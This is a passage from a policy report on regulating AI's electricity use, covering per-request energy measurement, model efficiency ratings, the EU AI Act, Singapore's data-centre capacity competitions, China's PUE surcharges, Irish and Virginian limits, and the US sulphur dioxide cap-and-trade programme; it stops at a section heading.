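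A law could use each measure for a different purpose. Energy per token suits comparisons of hardware and software running the same model. Energy per request suits disclosure, if companies also say what kinds of requests they counted. A rating that compares models needs energy per solved task, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

### How the model ratings work

The AI Energy Score, a project hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, gives models one to five stars. The project runs each model on identical hardware, using its own datasets, and measures how much energy the GPUs use. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation*, compare the stars to the energy ratings on refrigerators and want governments to adopt them. Two of the paper's four authors helped create the score.

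The December 2025 results included reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. On average, they used 30 times as much energy as models without this ability. Some used 150 to 700 times as much as the model they were built from, partly because reasoning models wrote 300 to 800 times as many tokens. If these ranges describe the same models, reasoning took no more energy per token than ordinary answering, so a per-token rating would not have shown the difference.

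ML.ENERGY, an academic benchmark, also measures GPU energy, but it runs models more like a commercial service does. This matters because a GPU uses much less energy per answer when it handles many requests together. *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2024), an early study of 1,200 image-recognition models, found that testing them one image at a time unfairly favoured large models. A small model leaves most of the chip unused in such a test, while a large one keeps it busy.

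Both projects measure only the energy used by GPUs, not by the rest of the server or the building. Bahi multiplies such results by 1.72 to make them comparable with fuller measurements. That ratio comes from Google's data centres and may not suit other companies.

Neither project can independently test models that companies keep on private servers, which include many of the most widely used ones. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), which compared 39 models for use in German public offices, had to estimate energy from the number of tokens and the size of each model. Where a company kept a model's size secret, the paper assumed one.

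### What recent measurements show

The best-documented figure for a commercial service comes from Google. In 2025 the company measured its Gemini assistant in normal operation and reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median text request. This figure includes the AI chips, the rest of the server, machines kept on standby, and the building's overhead. The chips accounted for 58% and standby machines for 10%. Google got 0.10 watt-hours with a narrower method that counted only active chips in well-used machines at its most efficient sites.

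Bahi adjusted 132 energy estimates so that they all counted the server and the building but not standby machines. After this adjustment, five estimates for typical answers from large commercial services fell between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. The often-quoted figure of 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request dates from 2023 and relied on analysts' early assumptions.

| Task | Central estimate (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Evidence |
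|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 estimates |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 estimates, 9 from one modelling study |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 estimates for openly available models |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | One analyst's own usage |

The evidence on energy use is good for short answers but poor for everything else. The figure for reasoning rests mostly on one modelling study and could be wrong by a large factor if that study made a bad assumption about hardware. The figure for agents depends heavily on the energy used to reread stored text, which no company has disclosed.

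These weaker estimates matter most for total electricity use. Bahi describes a day with 20 short answers, three reasoning answers, one long document, two images and one agent task. Together they use about 176 watt-hours, and the agent task accounts for 85% of that.

### Why a "typical" request misleads

Google's figure is a median, so half of the requests used less. A regulator needs the mean to calculate total energy. If nine requests use 0.2 watt-hours each and the tenth uses 5, the median is 0.2 and the mean is 0.68. Multiplying the median by ten gives 2 watt-hours, less than a third of the true total of 6.8.

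In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) estimated the size of this error in November. They simulated six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, on four model designs resembling large open models. They calculated each request's energy use by multiplying the number of tokens by the time per token and the power of the hardware, then adding overhead. The median request used 0.297 watt-hours and the mean was 0.797. The most demanding tenth of requests used 58% of the electricity.

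They then modelled an Australian university with 20,000 students. At the 2026 level of use, multiplying the median by the number of typed messages gave less than a third of the university's estimated 17.3 megawatt-hours a year. In a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents, the modelled total was 15 times the simple estimate, because each typed message led to an average of more than two calls to the model, often with long documents attached.

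The exact ratios depend on assumptions. Nobody has published the real mix of requests at a university, so Garland and Heneghan chose plausible shares for each kind. Their estimate for 2026 runs from 3.1 to 47.1 megawatt-hours. The part of their model that predicts hardware speed came within a factor of two of the measured speed in 12 of 13 cases that they had not used to tune it. The main conclusion doesn't depend on precise figures, since the mean will exceed the median whenever a few requests are far more demanding than the rest.

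A legal limit on the energy used by the median request would not restrain the uses that consume the most energy. A company could double the energy used by every agent task and still comply, as long as most requests were short questions.

### How quickly a limit would date

Google reported that the energy used by its median text request fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies that the earlier figure was about 7.9 watt-hours. A limit of 4 watt-hours, about half that level, would have seemed strict in May 2024. A year later, the median request used about 0.24 watt-hours, or 6% of that limit, so the rule would have required no further improvement from Google's chat service.

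The same limit would have banned a typical reasoning answer, which uses 4.7 watt-hours by Bahi's estimate. Companies began to offer reasoning answers widely around the time that ordinary answers came to use little energy. The limit would have been far too loose for ordinary answers and possibly too strict for reasoning models, which can solve problems that the old models could not.

Hardware tests also go out of date. Tschand and colleagues found in 2024 that efficiency on new language tasks had improved more than 100-fold in about a year, while progress on older image and speech tasks had nearly stopped. A single percentage for required yearly improvement would suit neither group. The EU's experience with ordinary servers suggests that lawmakers would struggle to keep up, since the Commission was still discussing a draft three years after its review of the server rules was due.

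Higher accuracy can also justify using more energy, up to a point. Among the image-recognition models that Yang and colleagues tested, the first tenfold increase in energy raised accuracy from about 40% to 80%. The next tenfold increase added seven percentage points, and the one after that added three. A uniform limit would mostly affect the most accurate models. Three points of accuracy may matter a great deal when reading a medical scan but hardly at all when sorting holiday photographs, and a regulator would find it hard to write that difference into a limit.

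### How companies could game a test

The EU's server regulation bans products designed to detect a test and change their behaviour to improve the result. A similar ban for AI would be harder to enforce. A server test uses fixed programs, just as a car's fuel-economy test uses fixed speed patterns, and an inspector can buy a server and repeat the test. A company that runs its own model can change the software at any time, and an inspector sees only the model's answers.

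The simplest way to game a measure of energy per unit of AI work is to make answers shorter. Garland and Heneghan warn that a model that writes less can seem more efficient because it does less useful work. Checking answer quality prevents this for mathematics or programming but is less reliable for open-ended questions.

A company could also store its answers to known test questions and return them with almost no new computing. Secret questions that change for every test would prevent this, but they would make results from different years harder to compare. A provider that sends easy questions to a small model could do well on a test of easy questions even if its large model were wasteful.

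A company can lower even an accurate average from real use without saving energy. The ten requests above used 6.8 watt-hours in total, or a mean of 0.68 each. If the company adds ten automatic suggestions that nobody asked for, at 0.05 watt-hours each, the mean falls to 0.365 watt-hours per request, while total energy use rises by 7%. A scheme that gave companies emission allowances in proportion to their AI output would also reward them for adding these suggestions.

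### What the EU's AI Act requires

Ebert and colleagues examined 11 jurisdictions and found only one law that requires energy figures for individual models, the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024. The requirement covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Their developers must document how much computing they used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. For "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, the act requires information only about computing resources.

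The act does not mention the energy used to answer requests (inference). Le Goff (2025), in *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI*, calls this a loophole, since inference often accounts for much of an AI system's consumption. The relevant annex lists energy consumption under the information a company must provide about how it developed the model, so it is hard to argue that later use counts.

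If the duty covers only the final training run, it may also miss most of the energy used in development. Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 5.7% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, while research and development took 64.5%.

A voluntary code of practice from 2025 partly fills the gap by having developers document the computing they use for inference. Most large AI companies have signed it, but they can leave it and show compliance with the act in another way. Authorities that receive documentation under the act or the code must keep it confidential, so customers cannot use it to compare models.

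*VERA* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking AI systems against the act, lists two further provisions. One calls for technical standards for reporting the resources that AI systems use, and the other encourages voluntary codes that cover environmental sustainability. The standards could eventually define what a company has to count, which would be useful even if the act never sets a limit.

### Ratings and the price of electricity

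Garland and Heneghan call standard efficiency ratings "urgently needed", despite the problems with any single number. They want companies to state the task, the number of tokens, the hardware, what equipment the energy figure covers, and whether it is a mean or a median. Buyers would then weigh energy alongside quality, price and speed. The ratings would be useful to a university or a government department, which can demand the figures in a contract.

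Ebert and colleagues go further by asking companies to display a rating wherever people choose a model, offer a "green" model, and leave reasoning switched off until the user asks for it. They also want companies to publish their yearly energy use, the number of requests, and how much energy use varies between requests. With those figures, outsiders could check whether a company's total energy use was large despite a low median per request.

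Switching reasoning off by default would probably save energy on simple questions. On hard questions, it could waste energy, as with model B, because people may ask several times before switching reasoning on.

Companies may object that energy figures would reveal trade secrets. Ebert and colleagues reply that energy per request depends on so many things, including the model's size, the software and the cooling, that a competitor could not infer any one of them. That argument is convincing for a yearly average but less so for the number of requests, which shows directly how well a product is selling.

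Supporters of ratings often point to the EU's energy label for appliances, which dates from 1994. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) cites studies in which such labels influenced what people bought, and notes that AI users can often choose between models but have almost no way to compare how much energy each uses. But an efficient refrigerator lowers its owner's electricity bill, while choosing an efficient chatbot usually doesn't change the subscription price, so an AI label would have to appeal mainly to conscience.

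One argument against regulation is that AI companies already economise because they pay for their own electricity. Tschand and colleagues attribute the 100-fold improvement on new language tasks partly to "intense commercial interest", and Google achieved its 33-fold reduction without any legal limit. This is good evidence that energy per request can fall quickly without regulation.

However, the electricity bill is probably not the main reason. A billion short answers a day at 0.34 watt-hours each would cost about €19 million a year at €150 per megawatt-hour, a small sum for a company with that many users. AI chips are expensive and scarce, so companies want as many answers as possible from each one. Yang and colleagues found that a chip running near its full power uses less energy per image as it processes more images per second. Getting more work out of each chip therefore also saves energy.

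The same incentive does not always lead companies to use fewer tokens. A company that charges by the token earns more when its model writes more, while one that charges a flat subscription has a reason to keep answers short. Neither pays for all the pollution or grid strain that its electricity use causes. Michael Vandenbergh, Ethan Thorpe and Jonathan Gilligan of Vanderbilt University argue that disclosure would increase efficiency and competition without slowing AI development, according to The Regulatory Review's *Why Responsible AI Growth Depends on Industry Transparency* (2026). Their case is strongest for energy per solved task, which customers cannot work out from the price of a token. A legal limit on energy per token would mostly require improvements that companies already have good reasons to make.

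## Singapore's rationed data-centre capacity and China's penalty electricity prices

Limits on PUE or on energy per token do not stop total electricity use from growing, so a government worried about its grid or its emissions may prefer to limit the total. Singapore decides how many megawatts of new data centres companies may build. China mostly lets the total grow, but several of its cities and provinces charge inefficient data centres more for electricity.

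### Rebound in computing

Rebound cancels more of an energy saving when energy is a large share of a service's cost. Energy is a small share of AI's cost. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 2 to 6% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Staff accounted for 29 to 49%, so energy was a larger share of the computing cost alone, but at most about 12%.

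If electricity makes up 10% of the price of AI, an improvement that cuts the electricity needed for each use by 10%, without reducing other costs, lowers the price by 1%. If people use 2% more AI for each 1% fall in price, AI use then rises by 2% and total electricity use falls by about 8%. By the rebound formula from the fuel-economy debate, total electricity use would rise only if each 1% fall in price raised AI use by more than 10%.

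Better chips have a much larger effect on demand because they lower nearly every cost of computing. Suppose a new chip has the same price and power draw as the old one but does twice the work. The table compares this chip with an improvement that halves only electricity use.

| | Halves electricity only | Chip that does twice the work |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per unit of work | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Price per unit of work | 0.95 | 0.50 |
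| Amount of work | 1.11 | 4.00 |
| Total electricity use | 0.55 | 2.00 |

All figures are multiples of the starting level. PUE limits hardly lower the price of AI and may raise it, since better cooling costs money, so rebound is a weak objection to them. Rebound does give good reason to expect growth from cheaper chips, but companies will buy those whatever the law requires of their cooling.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) names two conditions for this kind of rebound: greater efficiency and demand that responds to price. AI has plainly met the first, but the second is harder to measure. The IEA's figures imply that AI sites did about fifteen times as much work in 2025 while energy per task fell tenfold. If prices also fell tenfold and nothing else raised demand, each 1% fall in price raised use by about 1.2%, slightly more than the 1% above which total energy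 consumption grows. But the models also became more capable, which would have attracted users even at the old price.

In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) apply Jevons' paradox to AI. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Luccioni and her co-authors point out that NVIDIA shipped 3.7 million AI chips in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although each generation was more efficient. Average PUE also fell while data centres' energy use rose.

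These trends fit the paradox but don't prove it, because they don't show what would have happened if chips had not improved. Companies might have bought fewer chips, or bought more of the inefficient ones to meet the same demand. The fall in PUE is especially weak evidence, since cooling accounts for so little of the price of AI.

Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts of runaway energy use during the dot-com boom proved wrong, partly because they underestimated efficiency gains. In *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) found that computing in the world's data centres grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose only 6%, to 205 TWh. Energy per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year.

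The years of flat consumption show that efficiency can keep pace with rapid growth, but not that it lowers consumption. Some of the gains are hard to repeat because they came from companies moving work out of small server rooms with a PUE of 2 or more into large sites that were already close to the minimum PUE. US data centres used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

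Masley, in *Jevons' Paradox*, notes that many discussions treat the paradox as purely bad news, although people who use more of a cheaper service presumably benefit from it. That benefit matters to a government deciding whether AI is worth its electricity, but less to a grid operator with no spare capacity.

### Singapore's pause and the first allocation

Singapore has little land and generates about 95% of its electricity from imported natural gas. It stopped the construction of new data centres in 2019, according to *Singapore launches 200MW data centre call for application*, a briefing by the law firm Mallesons. In 2020, data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity.

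In 2022, Singapore replaced the pause with a competition for a fixed amount of capacity. The government planned to offer about 60 megawatts to applicants who could reach a PUE of 1.3 or lower. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to Equinix, Microsoft, GDS, and a partnership of AirTrunk and ByteDance. DayOne, which grew out of GDS's international business, is using its share for a 20-megawatt site whose first phase is due in 2026, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore's DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*.

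In May 2024 the government promised at least 300 megawatts more in its Green Data Centre Roadmap, a figure also given in Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Upcoming Data Centers in Singapore in 2026*. In December 2025 the Economic Development Board (EDB), which seeks foreign investment, and the country's media and communications regulator opened a second competition. EDB's *Launch of second data centre call for application* offered at least 200 megawatts, and possibly more for bidders with new sources of green energy.

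### How the second competition worked

The agencies received more than 20 proposals and announced the result on 21 August 2026. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026) lists the winners as Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres. Each provisionally received 50 megawatts and must build on Jurong Island, an industrial zone where the government is developing a low-carbon data-centre park.

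Bidders needed a PUE of 1.25 or better at full IT load, the top grade of Singapore's green-building certificate, and servers that met a national efficiency standard, according to Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application*. A PUE of 1.25 is hard to achieve in a hot, humid country. The industry average is 1.52, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), and a site at 1.25 uses 18% less electricity than an average one for the same computing. But the condition applies only at full load, so a half-empty site could have a considerably worse PUE without breaching it.

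The agencies then compared the bids on strategic, economic and environmental grounds. They favoured companies that would bring advanced AI computing to Singapore, do research with local partners, and get at least half of their power from sources such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or ammonia, and solar panels on the buildings. EDB did not publish weights for these criteria when it announced the result, so outsiders cannot tell how far a bid's clean power could make up for a weak research plan.

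The energy promises will be hard to keep. Supplying half of a 50-megawatt site's power, or 25 megawatts around the clock, would take almost a square kilometre of solar panels in Singapore. That is far more than would fit on a data centre's roof and walls, so the winners will depend mainly on fuels that are still scarce and expensive. EDB also states that liquid cooling can cut a data centre's energy use by over 30%. This looks optimistic if the baseline is an average site, because at a PUE of 1.52, removing all the cooling and other overhead would save only 34%.

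A rough calculation shows why the government wants some limit. Data centres drawing a constant 200 megawatts would use 1.75 TWh a year, about 3% of Singapore's electricity. If gas supplied all of it, they would emit about 0.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 1% of Singapore's 2030 national target of 60 million tonnes. Using clean fuels for half the power would cut that to 0.35 million tonnes.

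None of this determines the figure of 200 megawatts, and when EDB announced the result, it explained why it had picked these bids but not why it had offered that amount rather than 150 or 300. The quantity was already flexible in the first competition, when the government awarded a third more than it had planned. The agencies will consider in 18 to 24 months whether to hold another competition.

The two competitions have released 280 megawatts since 2019. Singapore already had about 1,400 megawatts of data centres when it published the roadmap, and the competitions do not limit how much electricity those sites use. Their owners can fill empty racks and raise consumption without entering a competition.

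The limit also makes existing capacity more valuable, because its owners face fewer new competitors. All four winners in 2026 already ran data centres in Singapore, and Equinix won both times. An auction would have given the government some of the value of these permissions. Restricting it to bidders who met the same conditions would largely address the usual argument for having officials choose the winners, which is that the highest bidder may contribute little to the local economy.

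### Across the strait in Johor

Some of the demand that Singapore turned away went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the causeway. The market-research firm DC Byte counted about 10 megawatts of data-centre capacity there in 2021 and well over 1,000 by 2024, including sites that were only planned.

Singapore's pause was one of several causes of data-centre growth in Johor. Johor also has cheaper land and electricity, and the AI boom began in the same years. The data-centre operator GDS provides more direct evidence that the pause moved projects to Johor. It announced a campus there in 2021, while Singapore was closed to new sites, and won capacity in Singapore only in 2023.

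Displacing data centres from Singapore to Johor can raise emissions. Peninsular Malaysia's grid relies heavily on coal and emits roughly 0.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a 100-megawatt site running constantly would cause about 660,000 tonnes a year there, compared with 350,000 on Singapore's gas-fired power. Singapore would record a saving in its national accounts even though global emissions had risen.

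A limit meant to protect Singapore's grid still works if data centres are built in a neighbouring country instead, but that country may then need a limit too. In late 2024, officials in neighbouring Johor, Malaysia, reported rejecting almost 30% of data-centre applications over several months to conserve power and water.

### China's PUE limits

China limits the efficiency of data centres much more than their number. Uptime Institute's *China* (2025) gives these national targets:

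| Data centres | PUE |
|---|---|
| New large sites, by 2025 | Below 1.3 |
| New or refitted sites in national hubs | 1.25 or lower |
| Existing sites, by the end of 2025 | Below 1.5 |

*How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) gives a 2025 PUE target of 1.25 for large sites in general. In important regions, a developer must meet the PUE target to get approval and an operating licence. This is a stronger sanction than a fine because it can stop a site from opening.

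The hubs belong to a programme that steers computing from the crowded east of China to western regions with more wind and solar power. Some of the hubs can meet a strict PUE limit more easily. Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, has an average temperature of about 6°C, so its data centres can use outside air for much of their cooling. But the city is also under extreme water stress, and most of its data centres use evaporative cooling, which consumes water.

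One rule comes close to a cap. When provinces replace old, scattered data centres with a new one, the new site should use no more energy than the old ones did. The rule covers only these replacements, and the government is encouraging the data-centre industry. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) concludes that Beijing appears to want computing to absorb surplus wind and solar power.

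China's national average PUE fell from 1.54 to 1.48 in the last year of a plan that began in 2021, according to Ye. That cut the electricity needed for the same computing by about 4%. Data centres' electricity consumption grew by 38% a year, or fivefold in total, over the five years to 2025, according to Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*. Estimates of total consumption vary widely. The IEA's figure for 2024 was 100 TWh, while the Chinese government's figure for 2025 was 150 to 200 TWh.

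### Beijing's surcharge

Local governments add their own penalties. Beijing, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Guangdong and Anhui all have pricing policies for data centres, according to the property company JLL (2025). Beijing's penalty is the easiest to calculate because the city published the formula in its 2024 *Work Plan for Optimising Existing Data Centres*.

The plan covers sites that use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average load of about 570 kilowatts. Since 2026, a site whose PUE was above 1.35 in the previous year pays extra for the electricity it would have saved at 1.35:

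**surcharge = rate × (PUE − 1.35) × energy used by the computing equipment**

The rate is 0.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour for a PUE up to 1.7 and 0.5 yuan above that. The example assumes a site whose computing equipment draws a constant 10 megawatts, or 87.6 million kilowatt-hours a year. The last column also assumes a basic price of 0.75 yuan per kilowatt-hour, close to the standard daytime rate in Beijing's 2020 price list for businesses.

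| PUE | Surcharge per year (million yuan) | Share of the basic electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.50 | 2.6 | 2.7% |
| 1.60 | 4.4 | 4.2% |
| 1.70 | 6.1 | 5.5% |
| 1.71 | 15.8 | 14.0% |
| 1.80 | 19.7 | 16.7% |

At a PUE of 1.6, the operator pays a surcharge of roughly half a million euros a year, compared with a maximum fine of €100,000 in Germany. But it was already paying 16.4 million yuan a year for the electricity it could save by reaching a PUE of 1.35. The surcharge increases the savings from better cooling by 27%, which will persuade some operators to upgrade, but not those whose upgrades would be very expensive.

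The city also offers grants of up to 1,200 yuan for each tonne of coal equivalent that a refit saves, up to 30 million yuan per project. The site at 1.6 would get a single payment of between 3 and 8 million yuan, depending on how officials convert electricity savings into coal equivalent.

The surcharge jumps by almost 10 million yuan a year between a PUE of 1.70 and 1.71, because the higher rate applies to the whole excess. An operator just above the step has a strong reason to move its meters or adjust its server fans instead of improving its cooling, much as Japanese carmakers added weight to reach an easier target. Charging the higher rate only on the part above 1.7 would remove the jump.

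A surcharge also works better than a fixed limit when more efficient servers worsen a site's PUE. If new servers cut the computing load from 10 megawatts to 8 and the overhead from 5 to 4.8, PUE rises from 1.5 to 1.6. Under Beijing's formula, the surcharge goes up by 0.9 million yuan, but the operator saves over 14 million on electricity, so it still has good reason to buy the servers.

### Enforcement and early results

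Beijing is connecting data centres to an online monitoring system and encourages independent tests of their PUE. A site that has fixed its cooling must run within the limit for three months before it can ask the city to lift the surcharge. The city also publishes the names of sites that comply.

In May 2026, China's industry ministry added computing facilities to its list for energy inspections, alongside steel and cement, according to Dialogue Earth's *China calls for supervision of energy use and emissions in AI infrastructure*. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026) has ordered checks on facilities with more than 800 standard racks.

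Operators first pay the surcharge in 2026, so it is too early to measure its effect. Existing data centres in Beijing averaged a PUE of 1.40 in 2025, according to the city's digital-economy plan for 2026 to 2030. The 2024 plan aimed to bring the average below 1.35 by 2027. The newer plan sets a binding target of below 1.35 for existing sites by 2030, which appears to extend the deadline by three years.

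The newer plan also sets a non-binding target of 20 million tokens per kilowatt-hour by 2030, up from 5 million in 2025. A fourfold improvement in five years is modest, given that energy per task has recently fallen tenfold in a single year. Operators could also reach the target without better technology, because a shift towards agents that reread long documents would raise the number of tokens per kilowatt-hour.

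A national notice of 15 June 2026 may weaken Beijing's surcharge. It lets provinces merge their penalty prices into a single surcharge of at most 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission and other departments* (2026). Allen & Gledhill's *China launches three-year action plan to accelerate energy efficiency and carbon reduction* describes the measure as part of a plan for key industries, and it is unclear whether the new surcharge will replace the charges on data centres. The effect would depend on which electricity the surcharge covered. For the site at a PUE of 1.6, a charge of 0.1 yuan on the excess would halve the bill to 2.2 million yuan, while the same charge on all the site's electricity would more than triple the bill to 14 million.

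Penalties in one city can also move computing elsewhere in China. JLL advises companies in Beijing that they can shift work to cheaper regions such as the north-west. According to China Policy's *the AI+ energy action plan*, training is fairly easy to move because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer, but inference has to stay closer to users. The national government wants such moves, and they reduce emissions if the western sites run on wind and solar power that would otherwise be wasted.

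### Connection limits in Ireland

Ireland limits data centres by restricting their connections to the grid. In 2021 its energy regulator told grid operators to consider whether the area was already short of capacity, whether the site would bring its own generators or batteries, and whether it could cut its demand when asked. The national grid operator then effectively stopped offering new connections around Dublin until 2028.

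Consumption kept rising because companies with earlier contracts continued to fill their sites. Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. A limit on new connections can take years to affect total consumption if the grid operator has already promised a lot of power.

In December 2025 Ireland's regulator adopted a policy that allows new data centres to connect to the grid again. Each must provide generators or storage, on site or nearby, that can match its demand, and must meet at least 80% of its annual demand with renewable electricity from new Irish projects. The generators protect the grid on windless winter evenings, but many will burn gas, so this requirement may increase emissions. The renewable requirement is meant to offset that increase over the year.

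### Local pauses in Virginia

Loudoun County in Northern Virginia has over 250 data centres, according to WTOP News' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). Luccioni and colleagues say the county uses a quarter of Virginia's energy, but that figure is probably the share of the state's electricity that all its data centres use.

On 1 September 2026, the elected board of Loudoun County, Virginia, postponed a decision on a proposal that would have stopped 23 projects (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*). On 17 November, it approved a pause on new data-centre applications. Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications*, reports that the pause will last ten months. Cornfield (2026), in *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*, reports twelve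 months and adds that the pause also covers electrical substations.

Opposition to data centres had been growing across the area. In September, neighbouring Prince William County ended automatic data-centre approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). A month later, Amazon dropped a data-centre project on a former university campus in Loudoun that residents and officials had opposed (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*).

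The pause in Loudoun does not limit the electricity that existing data centres use. County boards in Virginia control land use, while the state regulates the power companies, so a board can refuse a building because of its noise or its power lines without calculating how many megawatts the grid can carry. This makes a pause quick to adopt, but it gives developers little idea of what they must change to win approval.

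### Grid capacity and the worth of AI

A limit that protects the grid applies equally to a megawatt used for AI, a bank or a steelworks. Ireland's rules are close to this type, although they single out data centres because of their size and rapid growth. The grid operator can relax such a limit when a new power line opens.

Other limits require officials to judge the value of the computing. Luccioni and colleagues argue that governments can, and probably should, distinguish necessary uses of AI from unnecessary ones. For example, governments with a fixed energy budget might favour uses that serve the United Nations' development goals over personalised advertising.

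Beijing already makes a crude judgement of this kind. In 2021 the Beijing Municipal Government told districts to replace sites that store rarely used data with ones for AI and other computing. It also required data centres that serve outside customers to generate at least 30,000, 50,000 or 80,000 yuan in tax per rack each year, depending on the district. Tax receipts are easy to count, but ranking data centres by them would favour one that runs personalised advertising over one that stores a hospital's archive.

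Singapore combines the two approaches. It has reason to limit total data-centre capacity because land is scarce and it relies on gas-fired power, and officials choose among bidders partly by their expected contribution to AI and the economy. A company that wanted to store bank records would therefore have had a harder time winning capacity in 2026 than an AI company.

Officials would find it much harder to judge individual uses of a data centre than to judge bidders. The same data centre may be used for medical research and advertising on the same day, and a cloud company often does not know what its customers are computing. Officials could ask for a forecast of uses before they grant permission, but tenants change and the building may last for decades. A government that wants to discourage a particular use of AI could regulate that use directly, wherever the servers are.

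## The sulphur dioxide cap and a proposed cap-and-trade system for AI

Singapore's officials decide which companies may use a limited amount of new data-centre capacity. Under a cap-and-trade system, a government instead sets the total, divides it into allowances and lets companies buy and sell them. The United States has used this system to limit sulphur dioxide from power stations since 1995. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a similar one for AI. The American programme gave out a fixed number of allowances, but the AI proposal would give out more as companies did more computing.

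### How Congress chose the cap

Sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power stations turns into acid in the air and falls as rain, often hundreds of miles away. Air-quality rules from the 1970s made this worse, because electricity companies built more than 400 tall chimneys to keep the air near their plants clean, and these spread the gas over a much wider area.

Congress created the acid rain programme in 1990 to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by ten million short tons (2,000 pounds each) from their 1980 level, according to EPA's *Title IV Acid Deposition Control* (2015). *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) explains that nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of larger or smaller cuts. The target mostly reflected what people believed to be the "elbow" of the cost curve, beyond which each further ton becomes much more expensive to remove. The cut also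 had to be big enough to win over environmental groups and fulfil a campaign promise by President George H. W. Bush. Schmalensee helped prepare the administration's proposals, as an article by Joskow and Schmalensee discloses, so he is not a neutral source.

The cap is usually given as 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power stations emitted in 1980. The U.S. Code's *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units* sets a limit of 8.90 million tons from 2000, and the U.S. Code's *Phase II sulfur dioxide requirements* add 50,000 for plants in ten states. The EPA could also give out up to 530,000 bonus allowances a year until 2009, which raised the limit to as much as 9.48 million tons for the first decade.

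### How the EPA calculated allowances

One allowance permits one ton of emissions. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units. The next phase covered about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuel plant in the continental United States. For most of the larger and dirtier ones, the EPA used this formula:

**allowances per year = past annual fuel use × 1.2 ÷ 2,000**

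Fuel use is the average for 1985 to 1987, in millions of British thermal units (Btu), a measure of heat. The 1.2 is the permitted emission rate, in pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu, and dividing by 2,000 converts pounds to tons. A plant that burned 50 trillion Btu a year received 30,000 allowances. In the first phase the rate was 2.5 pounds, which would have given the same plant 62,500. Coal plants that already emitted less than 1.2 pounds per million Btu generally received enough allowances to cover their old emission rate plus 20%.

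If the results added up to more than 8.90 million, the EPA had to cut every plant's basic allocation by the same percentage. Because the formula used fuel burned in the 1980s, a company could not earn more allowances by burning more coal later. A plant that closed kept its allowances, while most new plants got none and had to buy them. The total therefore stayed the same however much electricity people used.

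Congress gave the allowances away instead of auctioning them, and used them to win support. Plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio shared an extra 200,000 a year during the first phase, and the law lists amounts for 11 named units. These favours determined who gained money but had little effect on which plants cleaned up, because a company with spare allowances could sell them.

### A trade between two power stations

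Suppose two plants each emit 60,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year and receive 30,000 allowances. The first can switch to low-sulphur coal for $200 per ton avoided. The second would have to install a scrubber, which removes the gas from the smoke, at $600 per ton.

| | First plant | Second plant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut without trading (tons) | 30,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost without trading | $6 million | $18 million | $24 million |
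| Cut with trading (tons) | 45,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Cost of those cuts | $9 million | $9 million | $18 million |
| Sale of 15,000 allowances at $400 | +$6 million | −$6 million | 0 |
| Net cost with trading | $3 million | $15 million | $18 million |

Each company saves $3 million, and emissions are the same as without the trade. If a third plant opens and emits 5,000 tons, it must buy 5,000 allowances from the other two, which then have to emit less.

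Monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and a company paid $2,000 for each ton it emitted without an allowance. Compliance was nearly 100%. Companies could save unused allowances for later years. Under the law, an allowance is not a property right, so the government can cancel it without buying it back.

### Emissions, costs and the cheap coal

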